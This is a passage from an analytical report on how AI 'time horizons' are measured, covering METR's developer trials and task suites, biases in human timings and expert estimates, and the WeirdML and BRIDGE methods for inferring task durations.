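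METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that would have shown a larger saving. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse. Some participants left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

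Withheld tasks can have a very large effect on the time saving a trial measures. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, plus one such 20-hour task. AI would cut the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer submitted only the eight short tasks, the measured saving would be 10%.

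The 20 hours in that account is also an expert estimate, of the kind that the first trial showed to be unreliable. METR therefore has good reason to think its raw result is too low but cannot reliably say by how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up developers and that the trial's method is no longer reliable. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks so that developers cannot hold back the ones where AI helps most.

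Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (late 2026) analyzes a rare alternative source of data, 4,271 task records from Kultrix, a small Ukrainian software studio. Some records come from people with access to an AI model and some from people without. Access was associated with a saving of about half an hour, or 9%, on tasks that averaged 5.6 hours. Not everyone with access used it, so the effect of actual use was probably larger. However, access wasn't randomly assigned, and the analysis couldn't adjust for who did each task. Logged times also cluster at eight hours. If people tend to record a full day regardless of how much they finish, the logs will miss much of the time AI saves.

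Estimates may change for the same reason. Jones suspects that developers will respond to AI by putting more functionality into a "one-hour task" and keeping the round-number estimate. The amount of work an expert estimates at one hour would then change over time, much as it can with a model's estimates. Asking experts explicitly how long a task would take without AI should help, but they will have less and less recent experience of working that way.

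### Experts and models compared

Human experts' main advantage is their knowledge of the work, which is probably why developers gave better time estimates than Claude for Anthropic's software tickets. Jones argues that models are very unlikely to give meaningful estimates because they lack suitable training data. Such data would need to include a task description, the code before the work began, the actual time taken and the developers' skills, but the main public datasets contain only part of this. Claude's estimates for the tickets were still good enough to count against the strongest version of that argument.

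Human experts lose part of their advantage over models when they don't know the project. SWE-bench annotators had time to get to know each codebase, but a contractor reading someone else's Codex request would have little more information than a model.

Experts are also easy to sway. Jørgensen describes how a client's budget or expectations can pull an estimate towards them without the estimator noticing, and even calling a project "small and simple" may have an effect. Researchers have found no reliable way to prevent this beyond keeping such information from the estimator. Models' estimates may well be biased in the same way, since a user who asks for a "quick fix" has already suggested a short duration. Researchers could easily test this by having a model rate the same request with and without the phrase.

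Averaging probably improves human estimates more than AI estimates. Jørgensen recommends combining independent estimates from people with different backgrounds because their errors partly cancel out, whereas errors that AI models share don't. But a fixed model is useful for tracking a trend because it estimates every month's tasks in the same way, which a changing group of annotators may not do.

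Cost usually determines whether researchers estimate task durations by asking experts, timing people or using a model. If an engineer needed ten minutes to rate each of the 7,524 code changes in Epoch AI's study, rating them all once would take about 1,250 hours and cost about $63,000 at METR's rate of $50 an hour. Timing people as they rebuilt the changes would cost far more, while a model can rate them all for a small fraction of either amount.

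Researchers therefore often check a model against a small set of human estimates. Jones criticizes papers that train models on such estimates and then score the models by how closely they match them, without using actual times. A model can match human estimates closely and still predict actual times poorly. GPT-5's estimates had a log correlation of 0.83 with those of METR's staff. If the staff's estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with true durations, as Anthropic's developers' estimates had with tracked time, GPT-5's correlation with true durations could be anything from 0.14 to 0.97. The more GPT-5 shared the staff's mistakes, the lower that correlation would be.

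Human estimates are useful for catching gross errors, such as a model's estimate of a month for an afternoon's work. To serve as ground truth, they need to be supported by some timed work, though even a small amount can reveal a lot. With seven timed attempts, Kwa and colleagues found an eightfold gap between estimated and measured times in the shortest SWE-bench band, but they had too little data to correct it because the four tasks in that band took anywhere from 8 to 84 minutes.

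## Timed human baselines: METR's task suites

METR timed people on a much larger scale for its own benchmark than for SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to set the task durations behind the first time horizons in March 2025.

The tasks came from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR also wrote 66 single-step tasks that take a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

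### How METR times people

For HCAST, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible and pays bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. It also records their screens and audio to catch cheating, including the use of AI tools.

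A program scores each attempt, and the attempt succeeds if its score reaches a target. The task's duration is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that one success is enough for a task to count as timed.

RE-Bench gave contractors eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR set the passing mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight-hour duration is therefore a time limit and doesn't show how long a person needs to solve the problem. The contractors could use AI tools, so the passing mark may be too high for an unaided person.

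METR's staff did the single-step tasks in a web app that didn't count the time spent reading general instructions, whereas HCAST times include it. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two such tasks can therefore have similar durations even if one involves much more actual work. This may partly explain why *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes.

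### Tasks that nobody completed under timing

When no contractor succeeds, METR estimates the task's duration from quality-control runs, in which somebody did the task without following the strict timing rules, and from how long contractors took on similar tasks. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates. Each task in the original suite has been completed by at least one person, so the missing timings don't mean the tasks are impossible.

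The share of estimated durations grew when METR enlarged the suite in January 2026. Most of the figures below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's announcement of the new version, but the count of 21 estimated durations in the original suite comes from Kwa and colleagues.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks with estimated durations | 21 | about 66 |
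| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Timed tasks of 8 hours or more | 6 | 5 |

The figure of 66 comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 29% of the durations in the new suite are expert values. Without the single-step tasks, which METR could time easily, the share of estimates rose from about 20% to 41%.

Of the tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more, 84% have estimated durations. The other five may well be RE-Bench tasks, whose duration METR set in advance. If so, METR timed none of these long tasks from start to finish.

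Errors in these estimates probably aren't independent either. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If METR estimates the durations of several tasks in a family from the same timed task, one unusual timing can affect all of those estimates.

### How Time Horizon 1.1 changed the trend

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, including 26 whose human durations it revised. It also switched testing software, which had little effect on the results.

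The new suite made recent progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The horizon of GPT-4 1106, a version from late 2023, dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the ratio between them went from 16 to 59.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the suite an improvement overall. The new horizons generally fall within the old uncertainty intervals. But the ratio changed a lot for two models whose abilities had not changed, and the share of durations that were estimated rose at the same time. The published figures don't show how much of the change in the ratio the estimates caused.

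### What happens to failed attempts

Of the 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues discarded the failures when calculating durations, partly because measuring how success rises with time would have required many more attempts. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise. METR's pay scheme contributed to the failures, because stuck contractors could often earn more by guessing or giving up and starting another task.

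Discarding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter, and a rough calculation shows the effect can be large. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. Suppose a task typically takes ten hours, 80% of people would finish within a factor of 3 of that time if they had no limit, and everyone stops after eight hours. About 40% would succeed, and the geometric mean of their times would be about 4.4 hours. A two-hour task with the same spread would be recorded as about 1.8 hours. The recorded durations would differ by a factor of 2.4, although the true ones differ by a factor of 5.

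Timed baselines can therefore suffer from compression too. More than half of baseline attempts fail on many of METR's longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in those durations and suspect they are too short. If so, METR's estimates of models' horizons are also too short, and it may be underestimating the pace of improvement.

One remedy is survival analysis, a statistical method that treats a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. It would increase the estimated durations, but it could overcorrect if the person gave up out of boredom or didn't know how to do the task.

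*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to estimate the bias from dropping failures. Including failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, so a five-hour horizon would become roughly six and a half to seven and a half hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Dropping failures therefore seems to affect the length of the horizon considerably, but its growth much less.

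### Few attempts and uneven skill

In the original suite, the tasks longer than a minute that METR timed have an average of about 3.5 successful human attempts each. If 80% of single timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, then 80% of averages of four timings fall within a factor of about 1.7, so the estimated length of a task with only one success is much less certain.

Random errors of this kind have little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied the durations by random factors based on the spread of real human times, and the projected growth barely changed. Overestimates on some tasks mostly cancel out underestimates on others, and the suite covers such a wide range of task lengths that even large errors don't obscure the trend.

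METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. If they were faster by the same factor on every task, using their times would shorten the time horizons but leave the growth rate unchanged.

The trend would change if the people timed on harder tasks were more skilled. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that can't be tested with the available data, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. If the people timed on long tasks were twice as fast as those timed on short ones, a job that would take an ordinary contractor 16 hours would go into the suite as an eight-hour task. Progress from short tasks to long ones would then look slower than it was.

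The durations of hard tasks can reflect stronger people's times even if METR doesn't assign its best people to them, because METR averages only successful times. If a mixed group attempts every task, nearly everyone succeeds on the easy ones but perhaps only the best few succeed on the hard ones.

### Contractors and maintainers

METR says, however, that its figures likely overestimate how long an expert would take, because its contractors know much less about the task than someone doing equivalent work in their normal job.

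Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on several issues from METR's own repository, including the repair to METR's plotting code discussed earlier. For four of these issues, they recorded times for both the contractor and the maintainer. The score is a maintainer's rating of the contractor's work. A score of 0.75 means the work could be merged despite small flaws, and 0.25 means somebody had to fix it first.

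| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |
| Reweighting a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |

According to METR's summary, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The last contractor's work wasn't ready to merge, so an acceptable fix would have taken even longer.

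The extra time varies much less than the ratio. Contractors needed 64 to 93 more minutes than maintainers on each issue, which would make sense if they spent most of that time learning the project and its tools. If a newcomer needs an extra 80 minutes on any job, a maintainer's ten-minute job takes the newcomer an hour and a half, and a 16-hour job takes a little over 17 hours. The longer job takes 96 times as long as the shorter one for a maintainer, but less than 12 times as long for the newcomer. A horizon measured in newcomers' time would then grow more slowly than one measured in maintainers' time.

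That extrapolation may not hold, because all four issues took maintainers 20 minutes or less and a week-long project could require days of learning. The gap is also probably smaller in METR's benchmark, whose tasks need little knowledge of an existing project. Contractors working on those tasks still spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to set up a network connection.

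### The dispute over METR's human sample

METR's chart of time horizons has influenced people far beyond those who study its methods. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it on X, with the implied or explicit message that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR, too, says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the people it times lack the context that employees have, its tasks are mostly technical, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. These caveats address the broadest misuse of the chart but leave open whether METR's contractors give a sound measure of human time.

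Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models. They expected about eight hours, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the contractors failed often enough that the result was about 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a 110-minute horizon in the same paper, so a literal reading would put it ahead of skilled professionals in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low.

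*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should use human success rates. METR holds models to a 50% success rate at every task length, although people succeed less often as tasks get longer. The paper proposes instead measuring the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of humans. On this measure, models would match human reliability in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

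The result depends heavily on how hard the contractors tried. According to a comment in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, if well-paid people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be only 35.9 minutes, compared with nearly five hours by METR's own method. The same assumption moves the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026, which the measure's proponents take as a sign that the trend is more reliable than the level.

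METR seems right not to treat these failures as a measure of what people can do. But the same pay scheme affected the times recorded for successful attempts. It rewarded speed and encouraged people to drop tasks that were going badly, so the remaining times probably come from unusually smooth attempts, which casts some doubt on the durations as well.

*How to game the METR plot* objects to the small number of tasks. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. At an average of 3.5 successful human attempts per task, the durations used to compare those models would have come from about 50 attempts. The topics of the tasks are also public, so a company could train its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

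METR accepts much of the criticism. In a note, one of the paper's main authors explains that the team did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both "super expensive". The team wanted to estimate the long-run trend, and the author warns against reading much into any one model's exact horizon. The author also says that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than 1.25-fold. That figure is a low minimum, because counting failed attempts alone changes horizons by more.

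The note defends the trend by arguing that, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time over several years. It also reports a concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that, since most of the longer tasks have no timings, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Over a short period, the frontier moves through a much narrower range of lengths, so an error at the top of the range has a larger effect on the measured growth.

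### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure precisely. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those tasks take humans. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and in March called that forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite.

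On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between Time Horizon 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

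The new tasks extend the measurement's range but depend even more on estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates, which METR itself lists as a limitation. The 27-hour horizon therefore depends largely on judgments about how long people would take. If those estimates were twice the true durations, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours.

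The estimates could also be too short. Earlier in the project, METR based its estimates partly on similar timed tasks. If it still does, dropping failed attempts from the timed data may bias the new durations downward too.

Faisal also cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 27-hour horizon is closer to three and a half eight-hour days, and it implies a success rate of only 50% on tasks of that length. The models can complete some week-long tasks, but not reliably.

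METR also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimization tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. Such a comparison can show who does better work without an estimate of how long the work should take, as RE-Bench's scoring does, but it can't by itself show how long a task takes.

Models did worse on tasks that depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, but its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgment tasks too. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

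Judgment tasks like these are hard to measure with a time horizon. To record how long a person takes, METR has to decide when the task is complete, and experts may disagree about whether an evaluation design is good enough. METR's new suite has only a few judgment tasks, so it gives little basis for predicting how fast models will improve on them. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to work with checkable answers, and no comparable figure exists yet for the rest of researchers' work.

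### Why timing gets harder as tasks get longer

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Timing a 40-hour task is harder because METR has to find a qualified professional who is free for a full working week, willing to work without AI and unlikely to give up halfway.

Suppose METR wanted four successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, and half of all attempts failed after taking just as long. It would need 9,600 hours of work, nearly four times the total for the original suite. At $50 an hour, the rate in METR's second developer trial, that would cost $480,000 before bonuses. The cost could be higher, since people failed more than half the time on many of the shorter tasks.

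Even 40-hour tasks would be too short to measure the best models well. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR also needs tasks that the model usually fails. With a 27-hour horizon and the steepness of β = 1 used earlier, the success rate falls to 20% only at 108 hours. Eight human attempts at one task of that length would take 864 hours, about a third of all the human time in the original suite.

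The models also improve while METR is timing people. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons roughly triple in the six months that METR might spend building tasks, recruiting people and checking their recordings. By the time the results are ready, the longest tasks may be too short to measure the newest models. An expert needs only minutes to estimate how long a task would take, whatever its length, so the pressure to use estimates is greatest for the longest tasks, where they are hardest to check.

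METR could still check its estimates without timing every long task. Getting one successful attempt on each of ten randomly chosen 40-hour tasks would take about 800 hours if half the attempts failed. If errors were as large as those METR has found in its researchers' estimates and in single timings, the ten timings would show the average bias to within a factor of about 2.4. That would be precise enough to detect estimates that were five times too long, but not to distinguish a 27-hour horizon from a 20-hour one. METR would also need to pay people enough to keep going when they got stuck, or the check would have the same bias towards fast, smooth attempts as the original timings.

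## Time horizons computed without timing anyone: WeirdML and BRIDGE

Because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, two projects have computed time horizons without new timings. For the WeirdML benchmark, language models estimated how long each task would take a person. BRIDGE infers task durations based on which AI models solve which tasks.

### How models estimated the WeirdML tasks

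WeirdML consists of 17 unusual machine-learning problems devised by Håvard Tveit Ihle. In one, the AI gets 1,000 sets of 512 points and has to write a program that recognizes which of five shapes is hidden in each set. The score is the program's accuracy on new examples.

In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, Ihle explains that there was no money to pay people to do the tasks, so GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long a median AI researcher would need, without AI help, to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The prompt described the task, the researcher's equipment and a limit of five scored submissions. It also included AI-written programs for the task, with each program's score.

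Ihle then turned each AI run into five results, one for each threshold. A run that scored 72%, for example, passes the first three thresholds and fails the last two. Ihle paired each result with all four estimates and fitted a logistic curve like METR's.

The 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled about every 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. METR's doubling time for models released since 2023 is similar, at 131 days or 4.3 months, but its horizons are much shorter:

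| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 h | 6.4 min | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 1.9 h | 18.2 min | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 h | 3.6 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 h | 12 h | 3.1 |

METR's figures for the first two models come from its original suite, and the others come from Time Horizon 1.1. The ratio falls because METR's horizons grew about three times as much as WeirdML's over these two years. It would probably fall further if all the figures came from the newer suite, since METR lowered its estimates for older models when it changed suites.

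Part of the gap may reflect a real difference between the tasks. When METR excluded its publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems resemble WeirdML's. But Ihle thinks the models' estimates are also too long.

### Checking the estimates against the author's own

The four models sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten about the same task. Before looking at their answers, Ihle estimated the times for three of the 17 tasks. Ihle's estimates were about a third as long as the models' at the 25% threshold and an eighth as long at 95%. The models estimated weeks or months for some of the highest scores, and Ihle argues that a person with that much time would find shortcuts, such as simulating extra data or labeling examples by hand. Ihle is less sure that the models overestimated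 at the lowest thresholds.

Ihle's own estimates could also be too short. In a discussion under *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, Ihle said that, after seeing many of the models' solutions, it wouldn't be fair to do an existing task as a human comparison. Seeing the solutions could also make the tasks look quicker than they would be for a newcomer, as probably happened with the SWE-bench annotators who had seen the accepted fixes.

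Adjusting all the durations to match Ihle's estimates makes the horizons three to eight times shorter. It also lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.4 to 6.8, because it shortens long durations the most. The adjusted horizons are close to METR's, which Ihle says is probably a coincidence. If Ihle is right, the models exaggerated differences in duration on these tasks, though three tasks are too few to establish that. On software tickets, Claude instead understated such differences.

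Ihle also fitted separate curves to GPT-5's results at low, medium and high score thresholds. The horizon was shorter at the higher thresholds, though all three curves should give about the same horizon if human time determined how hard a task is for AI.

Ihle isn't sure how much of this comes from errors in the estimates. GPT-5 passed almost all the low thresholds and failed almost all the high ones, so each curve had little data near its 50% point. Ihle also expects a real effect. One task might need a brilliant idea and very little code, while another needs a lot of routine code and no special insight. Both could take a person the same time, but AI would have a large advantage on the second.

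Durations adjusted with Ihle's estimates match METR's horizons better than the original ones, but they make the curves disagree more because they are shorter at the thresholds where GPT-5 usually fails. Ihle doesn't know how to interpret this.

The better consistency is weak evidence for the original estimates, because the prompt presented the AI-written programs partly as a guide to how difficult each score was to reach. If the estimators assigned a long duration to a threshold because AI models had struggled with it, AI success would follow the estimates more closely even if the estimates were no more accurate about how long people would take.

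### How BRIDGE turns AI successes into minutes

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) relies much more directly on AI performance. It adapts item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together.

They started with a table of which AI systems had passed which tasks. It covered METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and about half of the possible results were available. They then fitted this formula:

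p = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(θ − d)))

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the AI's ability, d is the task's difficulty and c is how sharply the task separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A task that only strong systems solve gets a high difficulty, and a system that solves such tasks gets a high ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

These difficulties have no natural unit, so the researchers converted them to minutes using METR's human times. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty. The line explained 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26.

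The same line then gives durations for tasks without human times. If a difficulty of 0 corresponded to 10 minutes, a task with a difficulty of 3 would correspond to about 115 minutes (10 × 2.26³). An AI with an ability of 3 would have a 50% horizon of about 115 minutes, because it has an even chance of completing a task of that difficulty.

Liu and colleagues took the best model from each two-month period and found that the horizon doubled about every six months. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of roughly two hours. The horizon for 80% success was about 40 minutes.

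The line explains 81% of the variation, but if the durations of METR's tasks typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, its estimate for a single task will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. BRIDGE should therefore estimate the average duration of many tasks more accurately than the duration of any one of them.

### Tests on tasks with known times

The researchers tested the conversion on two benchmarks whose human times they hadn't used to fit the line. The first was Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions, which records how long the first person or team took to solve each one. Liu and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two models that estimated the times from the task descriptions:

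| Method | Cybench estimates within a factor of 2 |
|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 12 of 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 13 |

Both models consistently overestimated. They were among Ihle's four estimators, so this somewhat supports Ihle's suspicion that the WeirdML durations are too long. But the prompt asked about an experienced security researcher, who would probably be slower than the fastest competitor.

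BRIDGE's result is impressive for a method that doesn't use the puzzles' content. However, the test included only puzzles that at least one AI had solved, since the difficulty of the others can't be estimated reliably. This excluded puzzles that people solve quickly but every AI fails, for which BRIDGE's estimates would be least accurate.

The other test used the annotators' time bands for SWE-bench Verified. BRIDGE put 41.6% of tasks in the right band, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.2, which was prompted to lean toward higher estimates when uncertain. But 261 of the 500 tasks are in the band from 15 minutes to an hour, so always choosing that band would have been right 52% of the time. BRIDGE's estimates contained some information about which tasks take longer, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 (0 means no better than chance and 1 perfect agreement).

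BRIDGE assigned only 18% of the tasks in that large band correctly. Its estimates for the benchmark center on 4 to 15 minutes, although METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes even on tasks from the shortest band. BRIDGE's durations are therefore probably too short for someone new to the code. One reason may be that models memorized some solutions in training, in which case BRIDGE rates those tasks as easy and assigns them short human times.

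### When AI difficulty sets the human duration

Memorized solutions are one example of a circularity problem. BRIDGE is meant to measure AI progress in human time, but for new tasks it estimates human time from AI performance. If the same AIs succeed and the same AIs fail on two tasks, BRIDGE will give both tasks about the same duration, even if one takes a person five minutes and the other a day.

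Adding comments to ten files in METR's codebase took maintainers about five minutes, but BRIDGE would estimate a very long duration because every model failed. BRIDGE could also overestimate durations across a whole field. METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a two-minute on-screen task could be as hard for AI as a software task of 80 to 200 minutes. Using a line fitted to software tasks, BRIDGE would estimate 80 to 200 minutes for the on-screen task.

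BRIDGE can also underestimate how long a task takes people. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. BRIDGE would give that work a short duration because AI does it well.

Even METR's own tasks vary considerably in how hard they are for AI at a given length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a similar statistical model and found that a sizable share of them were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long.

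How AI work is graded can also change BRIDGE's estimates of human time. Liu and colleagues included GDPval, a set of office and professional tasks, and had Gemini 3 Pro score the results from 1 to 5. They counted a 4 as a success, although the prompt defined it as "close to meeting the requirements". BRIDGE's estimates for these tasks cluster around 4 to 15 minutes, which seems very short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to reflect their real work. With a stricter judge, more AI attempts would fail and the estimated human times would rise, even though the tasks would take people no longer.

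The defense of BRIDGE is that its conversion to human time is based on human data and can be tested against other human data, and it mostly passed such a test on Cybench. If new tasks resemble METR's, the errors on tasks that are unusually hard for AI should also roughly cancel out the errors on tasks that are unusually easy, so the average estimated duration could be about right even when many individual estimates are wrong.

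That defense depends on the resemblance, which researchers have to check for each kind of work. METR left one benchmark out of its study of different domains because human time was too weakly related to AI success for a time horizon to mean much. BRIDGE would still produce durations for such tasks, so researchers would have to time people on a sample of them to discover the problem.

WeirdML is less circular, because its estimators read the task and could give a long duration to one that is easy for AI. The disagreement between the score thresholds shows that the estimates don't simply reflect AI performance. But WeirdML has no timed human work to correct the estimates against.

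### How independent the six-month doubling time is

Liu and colleagues' six-month doubling time depends heavily on METR's data, although they present it as independent support for METR's trend. Their only results for the earliest models, such as GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4, come from METR's tasks, and they use METR's human times to set the scale, so some agreement is expected. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability from METR's results and found that simply rescaling these estimates reproduced METR's published horizons almost exactly.

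The theoretical argument for BRIDGE's straight line also assumes METR's result that its time horizon grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues reason that if ability meanwhile rises steadily, it should rise in proportion to the logarithm of human time. The fit to METR's tasks supports the line without the theoretical argument, but only over the range those tasks cover.

Newer models provide more independent evidence, since none released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 has METR results in the data. But the connection to human time depends on few models. Only six AI models have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and one of them, GPT-4o, also has results on Cybench. No model has results on both METR's tasks and GDPval, so BRIDGE connects the two only through models tested on other benchmarks.

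Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of two hours is based only on SWE-bench Verified, which has hardly any long tasks. The estimate is compatible with METR's figure of nearly five hours for the same model only because METR's interval is so wide.

The doubling time also depends on how difficulty converts to human time. If each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, a six-month doubling time means that ability rises by about 1.7 units a year. If each unit instead tripled human time on longer tasks, the same gain in ability would mean a doubling time of about four and a half months. Finding out which conversion is right requires timing people, because it can't be determined from AI results.

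### Trusting the durations beyond the anchor tasks

BRIDGE has little human data for tasks longer than a few hours because METR timed few of them. It estimates that most tasks that require winning a medal in a Kaggle machine-learning competition take people 4 to 64 hours. These figures may be plausible, but they assume that the relationship stays linear for long tasks, where there is little or no human data to check it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same relationship.

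BRIDGE also can't estimate how long a task would take a person until some models succeed at it. If every model fails, the data show only that the task is harder than anything the models can do, not how much harder, so it could take a person two days or two months.

BRIDGE is therefore most trustworthy for estimating the average duration of software tasks that take minutes to a few hours and that some models pass and others fail. Several of the same models should also have been tested on both the new benchmark and METR's tasks. To test longer durations, researchers could fit the line using only METR's tasks under an hour and check how well it predicts the duration of the longer ones. A good result would justify extending the line somewhat beyond the range of METR's tasks, though hardly to projects lasting months.

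Even the shortest WeirdML durations aren't anchored to timed human work, and the 38-hour horizon could easily be several times too long. Ihle considers the trend much more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. That would be true if the models overestimated durations by about the same factor at every threshold, but Ihle's estimates suggest that the factor rises from three to eight, which changes the doubling time by about a fifth.

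Timing a few researchers would help considerably, because one person improving a program could pass several score thresholds and provide up to five human times in a single attempt. The highest thresholds would still be hard to check, because a researcher might have to work for weeks to test the models' multi-week estimates.

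## Work inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind: task length on real projects

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on the work their employees give to agents. Employees assign whatever needs doing, including vague requests and jobs that turn out to be impossible, whereas benchmark builders pick tasks they can fully describe and score. The writer Ramez Naam used the figures to argue that benchmark time horizons are tens of times longer than the tasks agents reliably complete in practice.

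### How OpenAI judged its researchers' tasks

The first figures appeared in September in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers tasks that researchers gave coding agents between January and July. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An "agentic classifier" judged whether each task had succeeded. This was presumably an AI agent that looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It doesn't disclose who or what made the estimates, but it was probably a model, as in the company's study of outside Codex users. It also doesn't disclose whether the estimates assume a human who already knew the project.

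OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the real one could be from 40% to 60%.

Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", which confuses how long the agents ran with how long the tasks would take a human.

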